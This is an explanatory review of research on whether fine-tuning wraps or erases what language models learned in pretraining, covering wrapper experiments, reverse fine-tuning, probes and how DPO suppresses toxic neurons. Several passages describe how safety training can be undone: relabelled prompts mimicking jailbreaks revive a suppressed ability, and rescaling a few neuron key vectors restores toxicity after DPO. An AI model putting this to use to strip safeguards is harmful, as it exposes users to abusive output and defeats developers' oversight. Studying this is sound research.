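# Evidence that fine-tuning wraps rather than replaces what a language model learned in pretraining

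## What it means for fine-tuning to wrap a pretrained model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training one from scratch takes trillions of words and, for the largest models, thousands of specialised chips. Many governments and public research bodies therefore start with a model that a foreign developer has already trained and released, and train it further on their own language and preferences. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that this lets a country inherit the foreign model's general abilities, add local knowledge and norms, and keep control of the finished weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. They also point out that most models called open-source are really open-weight, meaning that outsiders can download the weights but cannot fully see the training data or process.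 A country that builds on such a model therefore has reason to want to know how much of the model's earlier learning its own training removes.

Fine-tuning may change a model less than the change in its behaviour suggests. It is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset, usually at a lower learning rate, so that each step changes the weights only slightly. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely alters the model's underlying abilities. Instead, it typically adds a "wrapper", a small learned change that redirects or masks an old ability without removing it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar view as dominant in research on instruction training. If this view holds for national models, useful skills from the foreign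 base model survive local training, but so may habits that the local developer believes it has trained away. Jain and colleagues also warned that later fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task can accidentally remove a wrapper.

### The training sequence

Developers train modern language models in stages, and few document every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them all for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The developers first pretrained the models to predict the next word in up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of web pages, academic papers and code. In the next stage, called midtraining, they used another 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. They then trained the models on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. These stages produced base models,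 which continue text but have had no dedicated training as assistants.

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant by training it on example requests paired with good replies. For the next stage, preference training, the Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred of two replies while staying close to a frozen reference copy. They finished with reinforcement learning, which in its basic form rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and about nine for everything afterwards, including repeated trial runs.

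A developer who adapts somebody else's model often adds a stage of continued pretraining, which is more next-word training on large amounts of raw text, often in a new language, before any instruction training. The choice of starting checkpoint matters a good deal. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained both the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of recent news. The share of test prompts on which the chat version followed every instruction fell from 35.3% to 22.6%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly. *IKnow* (2025) addresses this loss of instruction-following in models of up to 3 billion parameters by turning the raw text into instructions and responses.

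Jindal and colleagues also found a repair that takes little compute. They subtracted the weights of the original base model from those of the original chat model and added the difference to the base model that had been further trained on news. The resulting model followed every instruction on 37.5% of prompts, slightly better than the original chat model. This is consistent with the view that fine-tuning adds to what a model learned in pretraining, but it does not prove it, since two weight changes can work well together even if one of them overwrote something.

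A foreign base, the open-weight model from another country on which a national model is built, may be either a true base model or an already tuned chat model. A national model built on a chat model also starts with the tone, refusals and opinions that the foreign developer trained into it after pretraining. A true base model in principle has had no such training, but the distinction has blurred in practice, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, before the point at which their model counts as "base". Sometimes only the chat model is available. They note that Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no released base version.

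### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can compute or produce, whether or not it normally does so. A disposition is what it tends to say or do by default, such as a political slant or a habit of refusal. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who use the word "propensity", put the difference into mathematics. For a capability of strength θ and a task of difficulty b, the standard model of test performance gives

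P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More capability always helps. For a disposition they multiply two such curves, so that, up to a scaling factor,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Success is likely only when θ, the strength of the system's tendency, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The paper's example is a system that likes red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads it to choose wrong, but if the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger bias does no harm. The system can compare the sums in both cases. In the paper's experiments, capability and disposition together predicted performance better than either alone.

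Evidence about a model's abilities need not carry over to its dispositions, or vice versa. A model may still be able to give a candid account of some event but never give it to an ordinary user. A disposition may also change a lot with no loss of ability, because it often depends on the balance between answers that the model can produce equally well.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies "caving", in which a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. The components behind this behaviour were already in the pretrained models, but how strongly a model caved depended on its fine-tuning. Meta and the Allen Institute each trained a chat model from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, and the hint raised the probability of the wrong option by 0.15 to 0.16 less in Meta's model than in the Allen Institute's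 Tulu-3.

Measurements of either property can mislead when a base model can't answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science, and notes that such a model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem when measuring how often models cave, or abandon a correct answer. Tuning seemed to increase caving in four models, but four of the six base models could barely answer correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When the researchers tested both versions in plain text, the increase vanished or reversed in three of the four models where it had appeared.

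### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests don't establish how fine-tuning changed a model's internal computation, so much of the evidence comes from inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. *TuCo* (2025) writes the final vector as the starting vector plus everything the layers added. These additions can then be split into a pretrained part and a fine-tuning part. Fine-tuning's contribution at each layer is the difference between the outputs of the tuned layer and its pretrained original when both receive the same input.

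Some of those additions come from attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Others come from neurons in the feed-forward part of the layer. Each neuron has two sets of weights, a key vector k that determines how strongly it fires and a value vector v that it adds to the stream when it does. (These are different from the "keys" and "values" in attention heads.) In a simple version, the neuron adds f(k · x) v, where x is the stream and f is a function that suppresses weak signals. A change in behaviour can therefore be shallow. Training can erase what the neuron contributed by rewriting v, but it can also shift x slightly so that it no longer matches k, which stops the neuron from firing but leaves v intact.

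A linear probe tests whether information is present at a given point in the network. Researchers record the activations (the internal numbers) at that point for many inputs and train a simple classifier to predict, say, the topic or the correct answer from them. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the information is there in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests which activations a model uses to produce its output. Researchers replace chosen activations in one run with those from another run or another model, then see how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues gave models prompts containing a misleading hint, then reset the output of eight attention heads at the end of the prompt to what it had been without the hint. In three models, this restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of held-out cases. Resetting random sets of eight heads restored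 it in at most 8%.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are both a training method and an experimental tool. They keep the original weight matrix W frozen and train only a correction ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Very little training can be enough to change how a model tends to behave. Gupta and colleagues trained an adapter for a base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a misleading hint, and in chat format the model gave in to such hints at least as much as one trained on 939,000 examples. A small correction does not necessarily wrap the pretrained model, however, since a low-rank change in the wrong place could disable a computation outright.

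### What can happen to an old capability

Suppose a pretrained model answers questions on some subject but declines to after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues, whose evidence comes from small models with known abilities, distinguished three explanations. First, the old capability may survive with minimal changes. The model still computes the answer f(x), but fine-tuning has added a late step g, the wrapper, which turns that answer into a refusal, so the output is g(f(x)). Second, fine-tuning may have deleted the capability, so that nothing in the network computes f. Third, fine-tuning may have amplified another capability the model already had, in this case declining politely, until it overrides the old one.

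They also defined a model as having a capability, within a stated range of inputs, if a simple linear readout from some layer gives the right answer, even if the final output is wrong. This definition makes the explanations testable, because they predict different results.

| What fine-tuning did | Linear probe | Intervention on a few components | Retraining on the old kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
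| Transformed the capability minimally (wrapper) | Old answer still readable, at least before the wrapper acts | Removing the wrapper brings the old behaviour back | Fast return |
| Deleted the capability | No better than on a model that never had it | No small edit brings it back | No faster than learning it new |
| Amplified another capability | Old answer still readable | Weakening the favoured capability lets the old one through | Fast return |

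Probes and retraining can distinguish deletion from the other outcomes, but only an intervention has much chance of distinguishing a wrapper from amplification. That second distinction may not matter much to a country that wants to know whether a foreign trait is gone, since the trait is still in the weights either way. One round of training can also wrap one ability and destroy another.

A model's outputs alone can't show whether fine-tuning removed what the model learned in pretraining or only suppressed it. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 methods for making image classifiers forget part of their training data. Most methods suppressed the information at the final decision but left it recoverable from intermediate layers. Recovery was also high in models they had retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because those models still had the general visual features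 from pretraining. This complicates the use of internal readouts, since some of what a readout finds may be general knowledge from which the specific item is easy to reconstruct.

### Three levels of proof

The weakest claim is that the information is present. A probe can support this claim if the same probe does worse on a suitable comparison model. Without that comparison, a good score may reflect general features of the kind Jang and Lee found, or the probe's own training.

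A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the information. To show this, a researcher has to change the relevant activations or weights and find that the output changes as predicted, while similar changes elsewhere have little effect. The locations used for comparison need to be chosen carefully. When Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between two training stages of Tulu-3, swapping them in some randomly chosen sets of layers changed the behaviour about as much as swapping them in the layers they had singled out. Those random sets included a layer through which the effect passes. With new random sets that excluded that layer, the swaps moved the behaviour less than 30% of the way from one stage to the other.

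The remaining claim is that a fine-tuned model can recover the old behaviour faster than a control model that was not exposed to it in pretraining can learn it. Researchers test this by reverse fine-tuning, in which they train the fine-tuned model again on its earlier kind of data and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns. The control is needed because any competent model learns new things from examples, so a quick return proves little by itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the standard control as a model retrained from scratch on the same data minus the part to be forgotten.

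Even with a control, the two kinds of learning are easy to confuse. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start with the same score and both improve with training. They propose a measure that takes the model's loss on each training example before training on it, subtracts the finished model's loss on new examples, and adds up the differences. The sum estimates how much usable information training had to supply. When a capability is latent, a few examples may be enough, because they only have to indicate which existing ability to apply. Rapid early progress can also come just from learning the answer format, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself. Its argument rests on proofs and toy models.

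Slow recovery does not by itself establish that a model knew nothing about a subject. *DETER* (2026) counts how many tokens of biomedical text a model needs before it predicts such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Models trained to suppress the subject during pretraining needed more than twice as many tokens as models whose pretraining data had only been filtered to remove it. A model can evidently be harder to teach than one that has merely seen less of the subject. A filtered model is also an imperfect substitute for one that was never exposed to the subject, because it can still learn something about the subject despite careful filtering. Building a proper control for a large model means repeating most of its training, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about $2.75 million.

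## Experiments on small models with known capabilities

Researchers seldom know exactly what a large model learned in pretraining, and they can rarely afford to train a second copy that never learned it. Small models avoid both problems. Jain and colleagues chose what each of their models could do before fine-tuning, fine-tuned it on something else, and then looked for the original ability. Their paper, first released in November 2023, introduced the word "wrapper" in this sense and reverse fine-tuning as a test.

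Some of their models came from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program, such as one that counts the letter a, into the weights of a three-layer transformer. A compiled model's capabilities are known exactly, but most of its weights are zero and it looks nothing like an ordinarily trained model. The researchers therefore also trained transformers of about 3 million parameters on strings of letters that followed a fixed set of grammar rules.

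### Strongly and weakly relevant capabilities

Jain and colleagues test for a capability by checking whether a linear readout from some layer gives the right answer f(x), but only for inputs x within a stated range. They point out that an 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

Whether fine-tuning reuses an old capability depends on how well that capability suits the new task. Suppose an old capability f, followed by a small extra step g, gives the right answer on every example in the fine-tuning data. If g(f(x)) is also right for all other inputs of the new task, f is strongly relevant. If g(f(x)) is right only because of a coincidence in the fine-tuning data, f is weakly relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to continue a film review in the same tone. The ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant, while the ability to spot negative words is only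 weakly relevant because it works on many reviews but fails on one that calls a film "definitely not bad".

### The counting shortcut

In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count letters, usually a's, and to do four other families of tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, they fixed the number of b's at one more than the number of a's, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

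The string *c a b a b b c* has two a's and three b's, so the shortcut gives the right answer, 2 + 1 = 3. The string *b a b b c b c* has one a and four b's, so the shortcut gives 2 when the right answer is 4. If every training string has exactly one more b than a, nothing in training penalises the shortcut. The old capability f is then counting a's, and the wrapper g is adding one.

Jain and colleagues varied how many of the counting examples in pretraining involved b's rather than a's. When only 0.1% did, the pretrained model got 27.1% of b-counts right, so its most useful ability was counting a's. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on strings with the fixed gap, such models scored at least 99.9% on new strings with the gap and at most 1.6% on strings without it, at all three learning rates for which the paper lists results. When half of the fine-tuning strings lacked the gap, the models learned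 to count b's properly at the two higher rates, scoring 98.1% and 99.9% on strings without the gap. At the lowest rate, the score was only 23.7%.

Models that had often counted b's in pretraining started at 99.9% accuracy and stayed there as long as a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. When none did, even these models drifted from their correct method towards the shortcut, which also fit the fine-tuning data. At the middle learning rate, their accuracy on strings without the gap fell to 19.6%.

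### Four tests for the old ability

Fine-tuning often made the models fail at their original task. In one case, accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 17.5%. The researchers tested in four ways whether the models had lost the ability itself.

They tried deleting neurons, which they chose by estimating how much removing each weight w would help with the old task. Setting w to zero changes that task's loss L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so removing the weights with the largest w · ∂L/∂w should help most. In models that had learned the shortcut at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on b's. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 points, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the fixed gap.

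This kind of pruning is a little like retraining, because the neurons were chosen using examples of the old task. But deleting 15 neurons could hardly build a counter from nothing, so the result is good evidence that the counter was already there. Other fine-tuning methods may not leave such a small set of neurons to delete, and DPO in particular seems to spread small changes over many neurons.

Linear probes could still read the number of a's from most of the fine-tuned models about as well as from the pretrained one. This is less surprising for models that used the shortcut, because they had to compute the number of a's before adding one to it. Models that had no shortcut available and had to count the b's themselves are more informative. Probes on these models still worked at the small learning rate, but they lost accuracy at the medium rate if counting b's had been rare in pretraining.

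Even a failed probe does not prove that fine-tuning deleted the knowledge, because the network could hold the number of a's in a form that a linear probe misses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects to a similar test of how superficial fine-tuning is, arguing that there is no reason to count only linearly encoded knowledge.

Attention patterns were more direct evidence in the compiled models, whose original program attends only to a's. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the models still attended to the a's. This result also needs care, because without a shortcut in the training data these models had not really learned the new task and got only 27.2% of b-counts right. At a learning rate ten times higher, they got 98.8% right and attended to the b's, but they still attended to the a's too. When every training string had the fixed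 gap, attention stayed almost entirely on the a's even at the higher rate.

The remaining test, reverse fine-tuning, trained models that now counted b's to count a's again, using a lower learning rate than before so that the weights could change only slightly. The comparison model had learned in pretraining to count b's but not a's, and was then fine-tuned to count a's. It needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. The reverse fine-tuned models regained the ability to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps if they had a strongly relevant capability, and in about 3,000 steps if they had only a weakly relevant one.

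The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is much smaller than the gap between a few hundred and 4,500. Both gaps suggest that something remained from pretraining, but in the weakly relevant case the models had to relearn a fair amount. How quickly a model recovers therefore depends on what else it learned in pretraining as well as on the fine-tuning.

### Deliberate attempts at removal

In most of these experiments, the fine-tuning task did not require the old ability. Jain and colleagues also tried to remove it on purpose, by training models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning still restored the correct behaviour faster than training from scratch or fine-tuning the comparison model, and probes could still recover the number of a's.

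Another experiment imitated jailbreaking, the use of unusual prompts to get round a model's safety training. During pretraining, three labels all meant "count", but two of them appeared only with the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the third label. Afterwards the model could no longer count a's when given that label, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. The probes found the number of a's in the middle layers whichever label the input had. Testing only the third label would have made it seem that the model had lost the ability.

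### When fine-tuning does more damage

The results depend heavily on the learning rate. For compiled counters, after fine-tuning at a rate of 10⁻², reverse fine-tuning at a hundredth of that rate could restore the original capability. After fine-tuning at 10⁻¹, reverse fine-tuning at 10⁻³ did not restore it. Jain and colleagues conclude that the larger rate had damaged the capability.

A second compiled program shows how this can happen. It found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in one layer and reading off the right position in another, and the researchers fine-tuned it to read a different position. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, only the reading step changed, and the model got 91.1% of test strings right. At 10⁻³, fine-tuning distorted the sorting and the score was 28.5%. At 10⁻¹, the sorting was again distorted but the model scored 99.3%, so it must have found another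 way to do the task, which looks much more like replacement than wrapping.

The small models that acquired their abilities by training were more robust. Even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate tested on them, reverse fine-tuning at a lower rate restored the old task. But probes did worse on these models, especially when the old capability was only weakly relevant. When the data contained no shortcut, pruning also failed to find a compact wrapper.

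The paper restricts its claim to fine-tuning at a learning rate "often one to three orders of magnitude lower" than the pretraining average. Ordinary instruction tuning fits this description. Long continued pretraining of a foreign base model at a higher rate may differ from the kind of training these experiments tested.

### Plot twists in children's stories

Jain and colleagues repeated the reverse fine-tuning and probing tests on models that write stories, a task closer to what language models do than counting letters. They pretrained transformers with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions, such as to include a twist or a bad ending. The researchers then tried to train away the models' ability to write twists.

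All of the researchers' methods removed stories with twists from the fine-tuning data, and "filtering" did only that. "Mix and match" also changed the instructions, so that requests for a twist came with stories that contained foreshadowing. "Randomisation" attached requests for a twist to stories without one, which trained the model to ignore the request. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, along with a control model pretrained without any twist stories, on stories that all had twists. A classifier with 92% accuracy judged whether the models' new stories contained twists.

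| Model before retraining on twists | Twists at start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medium learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation, medium rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, medium rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, small rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation, small rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
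| Mix and match, small rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Never-exposed control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The cleanest comparison is between the control and the randomisation models, which all wrote twists in 12% of their stories at the start. After 30 steps the control had reached 31%, while the randomisation models had reached 56% and 44%. The control was still behind after 300 steps but had caught up by 3,000. The other fine-tuned models are less informative because they still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories at the start. Fine-tuning had only partly suppressed the behaviour, so there was less to recover.

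The percentages are also noisy, as the drop from 88% to 50% in one row suggests. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. If so, 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five, a difference that could easily be chance.

The loss on twist stories, which measures how well a model predicts their text, is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss than the control ever did. The control eventually wrote twists about as often as the fine-tuned models, so their remaining advantage was in predicting the text of such stories rather than in producing a twist on request.

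Probes for twists also did nearly as well on models fine-tuned at the small learning rate as on the original, and somewhat less well at the medium rate. As a check, the researchers probed for features they had not tried to remove, such as foreshadowing and bad endings, and found negligible differences between the models. But the twist probes test whether a model represents that a story it is reading has a twist. A model needs something like that to write twists, but probably needs other things too.

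### Later controlled experiments

Other researchers have tended to generalize from these results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites Jain and colleagues as part of the evidence that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to what is already in a model. It adds that training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore be easy to undo. Later experiments only partly support this view.

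A follow-up with the same first author, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), used a similar small transformer and artificial data to study safety training. Fine-tuning separated the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs into distinct clusters. To check the toy results against real models, the paper also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Such clusters would allow a model to answer safe inputs and refuse unsafe ones without erasing the knowledge needed to answer them, but they don't show that this knowledge survived.

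A single mechanism may also suppress several abilities at once. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) used ordinary unlearning, or training meant to remove a behaviour, to suppress two tasks in a one-layer transformer. Retraining the model on either task then raised its score on the other by 0.43 on average. The model received no new examples of the other task, so this gain is hard to explain if unlearning had deleted the ability. The paper's alternative method seems to create a separate inhibitor for each task, and with it, retraining on one task no longer brought back the other. The way developers suppress an ability can therefore affect how easily it is revived by accident, even when the ability remains in the weights.

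Pretraining may also affect how much of a model's earlier learning survives later training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks and then retrained them on earlier ones. The pretrained model regained its best performance in less than 10% of the original number of steps. A model without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as the first time. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

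*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that five updates on new problems restored at least half of the accuracy that a mathematics adapter had lost in instruction tuning. Before that tuning, its developers had trained the adapter repeatedly on the same solutions. The same kind of retraining changed the accuracy of a comparison model, which had seen each solution once and lost almost nothing, by no more than 0.6 points, so the five updates probably didn't simply teach new mathematics. But the comparison model was already near its ceiling, at about 95%, so this result can't show how fast a model with no earlier exposure would learn.

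The strongest challenge to a general wrapper theory comes from *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), which argues that some earlier studies found mostly enhanced versions of old mechanisms because they used tasks the pretrained model was already good at. In its experiments, models fine-tuned on mathematics tasks they were initially poor at formed new circuits, or groups of components that work together to produce the answer. Most of the change was in the connections between components rather than in which components took part. This is compatible with the counting experiments, where models also learned to count b's properly when they had no shortcut and a high enough learning rate. A new circuit for one task does not mean that fine-tuning has deleted an old one.

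In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) examined how fine-tuning adds new knowledge. He trained small transformers on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained only city codes and answers, not coordinates, but a linear probe could recover a map of the world from the models' activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model trained on all seven kinds of question on questions about them.

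If fine-tuning simply built on the shared map, a model that learned about Atlantis through one kind of question should have been able to answer the other kinds. Models trained on angles could do this to a significant degree, but models trained on distances could not do it at all. Adding distance questions to another task gave worse results than training on that task alone. Park also used a probe trained on ordinary cities to locate the Atlantis cities, and its errors were nearly ten times larger for models whose fine-tuning had included distances. A model that had seen Atlantis from the start of pretraining located those cities as well as any others, so their position in the ocean was not the problem.

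Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the network's representation that the other tasks do not use. His evidence is correlational and comes from small models with one architecture. If something similar happens in large models, a developer who teaches a foreign base model new local facts could find that it reproduces them in the trained format but cannot use them to answer other kinds of question.

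## How preference training suppresses toxic output

The small-model experiments tested ordinary fine-tuning, but developers usually add preference training, partly to stop a model from producing abusive or dangerous text. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes preference training with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs of replies. It also names two other Arabic-centred models, Allam and Fanar, whose developers used DPO.

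The most detailed evidence about what DPO does inside a model concerns toxic language, which researchers can provoke with known prompts and score automatically. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to reduce toxic output from GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. It concluded that the model could still produce toxic text and had learned to bypass the neurons that promote it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the first paper, tested this explanation on four models and found it incomplete.

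### The DPO loss

Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋. DPO compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. For any reply y, let

r(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x),

which measures how much more likely training has made that reply. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)]),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β is a constant, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1.

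At the start the two models are identical, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 3. The difference in brackets is then 5. With β = 0.1, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. As the gap grows, each training step changes the weights less. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) explains, because a larger β makes the loss flatten out after a smaller change.

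The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so training does little to remove a habit that appears equally in both. The frozen copy is typically the instruction-tuned model, according to *Jais 2*. If a developer built that model from a foreign base model, DPO mostly leaves inherited habits unchanged where the preference pairs don't cover them.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer, also called an MLP, adds up its neurons' value vectors, each weighted by the neuron's activation mᵢ:

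MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Here x is again the residual stream, and kᵢ is the key vector of neuron i. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 such neurons, or 98,304 in total.

A neuron's value vector makes some words more likely relative to others. If e is the model's vector for a word, adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream multiplies that word's score by exp(mᵢ e · vᵢ), before the model rescales the scores into probabilities. A neuron whose value vector points in the same direction as the vectors for swear words makes swearing more likely whenever it fires.

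To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments. They used 561,808 labelled comments, and the probe was 94% accurate on the tenth they held back for testing. Because the probe is a direction in the residual stream, they could compare it with the model's value vectors, and they collected the 128 most closely aligned with it. Some of the closest matches promoted swear words, others insults such as "hypocritical" and "idiots", and others sexual terms.

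The researchers then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity and scored its continuations with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the last layer lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of a single neuron in layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. Both changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as DPO later did.

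DPO requires pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The researchers prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and used its most likely continuation as the preferred reply. For the rejected reply, they used the same probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. The experiment is a little circular because the training data contained the kind of toxicity that the probe detects, and the researchers then looked for the effect in neurons chosen with that probe. Training on human-written insults might have changed other parts of the model.

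### How small changes add up to an offset

Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, was above 0.99 for every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared before and after DPO, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons. But these neurons fired less on the same prompts after training, so their input must have changed.

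On any given word, most neurons are inactive. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives inactive neurons a small negative activation rather than exactly zero. DPO slightly altered the value vectors of many of these neurons. Because the model multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation, a change to the vector pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction when the activation is negative. Lee and colleagues found that, in the layers just before layer 19, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the resulting shift in the stream.

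Each push is tiny, but the pushes add up across neurons and layers. By the time the stream reaches a toxic neuron, it matches the neuron's key vector less closely than it did before preference training, so the neuron fires weakly. The paper calls this accumulated shift an offset.

Tens of thousands of neurons could contribute to the offset, though the paper does not count them. The 19 layers before layer 19 (counting from 0) contain 77,824 neurons, and Yang and colleagues later found that 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have negative average activations on these prompts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of 38,000 inactive neurons has an activation of −0.05, and training moves its value vector by 0.001 along a toxic neuron's key vector, which has length 1. Each neuron then pushes the stream by 0.00005 in the opposite direction, and together they lower the toxic neuron's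 input by 1.9.

### Switching the toxic neurons back on

If the toxic neurons are intact but underused, making them more sensitive should bring the behaviour back. Without further training, Lee and colleagues made the key vectors of the seven neurons most closely aligned with the probe ten times larger. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

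GELU multiplies a neuron's input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative inputs become almost zero.

| Situation | Input to the neuron | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 2 | 1.95 |
| After an offset of −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Same offset, key ten times larger | 1 | 0.84 |
| After an offset of −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
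| Same offset, key ten times larger | −1 | −0.16 |

With an offset of −1.9 the neuron is barely on, and the larger key restores over two-fifths of its old activation. With a slightly bigger offset its input is negative, and the larger key only makes it more negative. Scaling amplifies whatever still fires but does not move the threshold, which stays at zero. The paper describes the change as enlarging the region of inputs that set off the neuron. In its own equation, which leaves out bias terms, that region stays the same and the response within it gets stronger. (The real neurons do have biases, so their thresholds may shift somewhat.)

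The test shows that the toxic weights still work and that a small edit can overcome DPO's effect. It doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by suppressing those seven neurons, because amplifying a few strong sources of toxic words could outweigh suppression elsewhere in the model. The paper also doesn't report scaling seven other neurons, or the same seven in the original model, for comparison.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

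Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of the toxic neurons directly. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and on three newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by reducing these neurons' activations, this patch alone should have removed most of the toxicity.

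Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe achieved less than a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity in every model: 23.9% in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter definition counted only neurons that clearly favour toxic words, between 3 and 59 per model. These accounted for 19.7% of the reduction in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the others.

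The 256 toxic neurons still matter more than their number would suggest, since they make up only about 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 0.06% of those in Llama. But most of DPO's effect comes from elsewhere, especially in the newer models.

The paper traces the rest to small shifts in activation across the whole network. A neuron whose value vector points in the toxic direction pushes the residual stream towards less toxic output when its activation falls, and a neuron whose value vector points the opposite way does so when its activation rises. Yang and colleagues also separated neurons by whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups.

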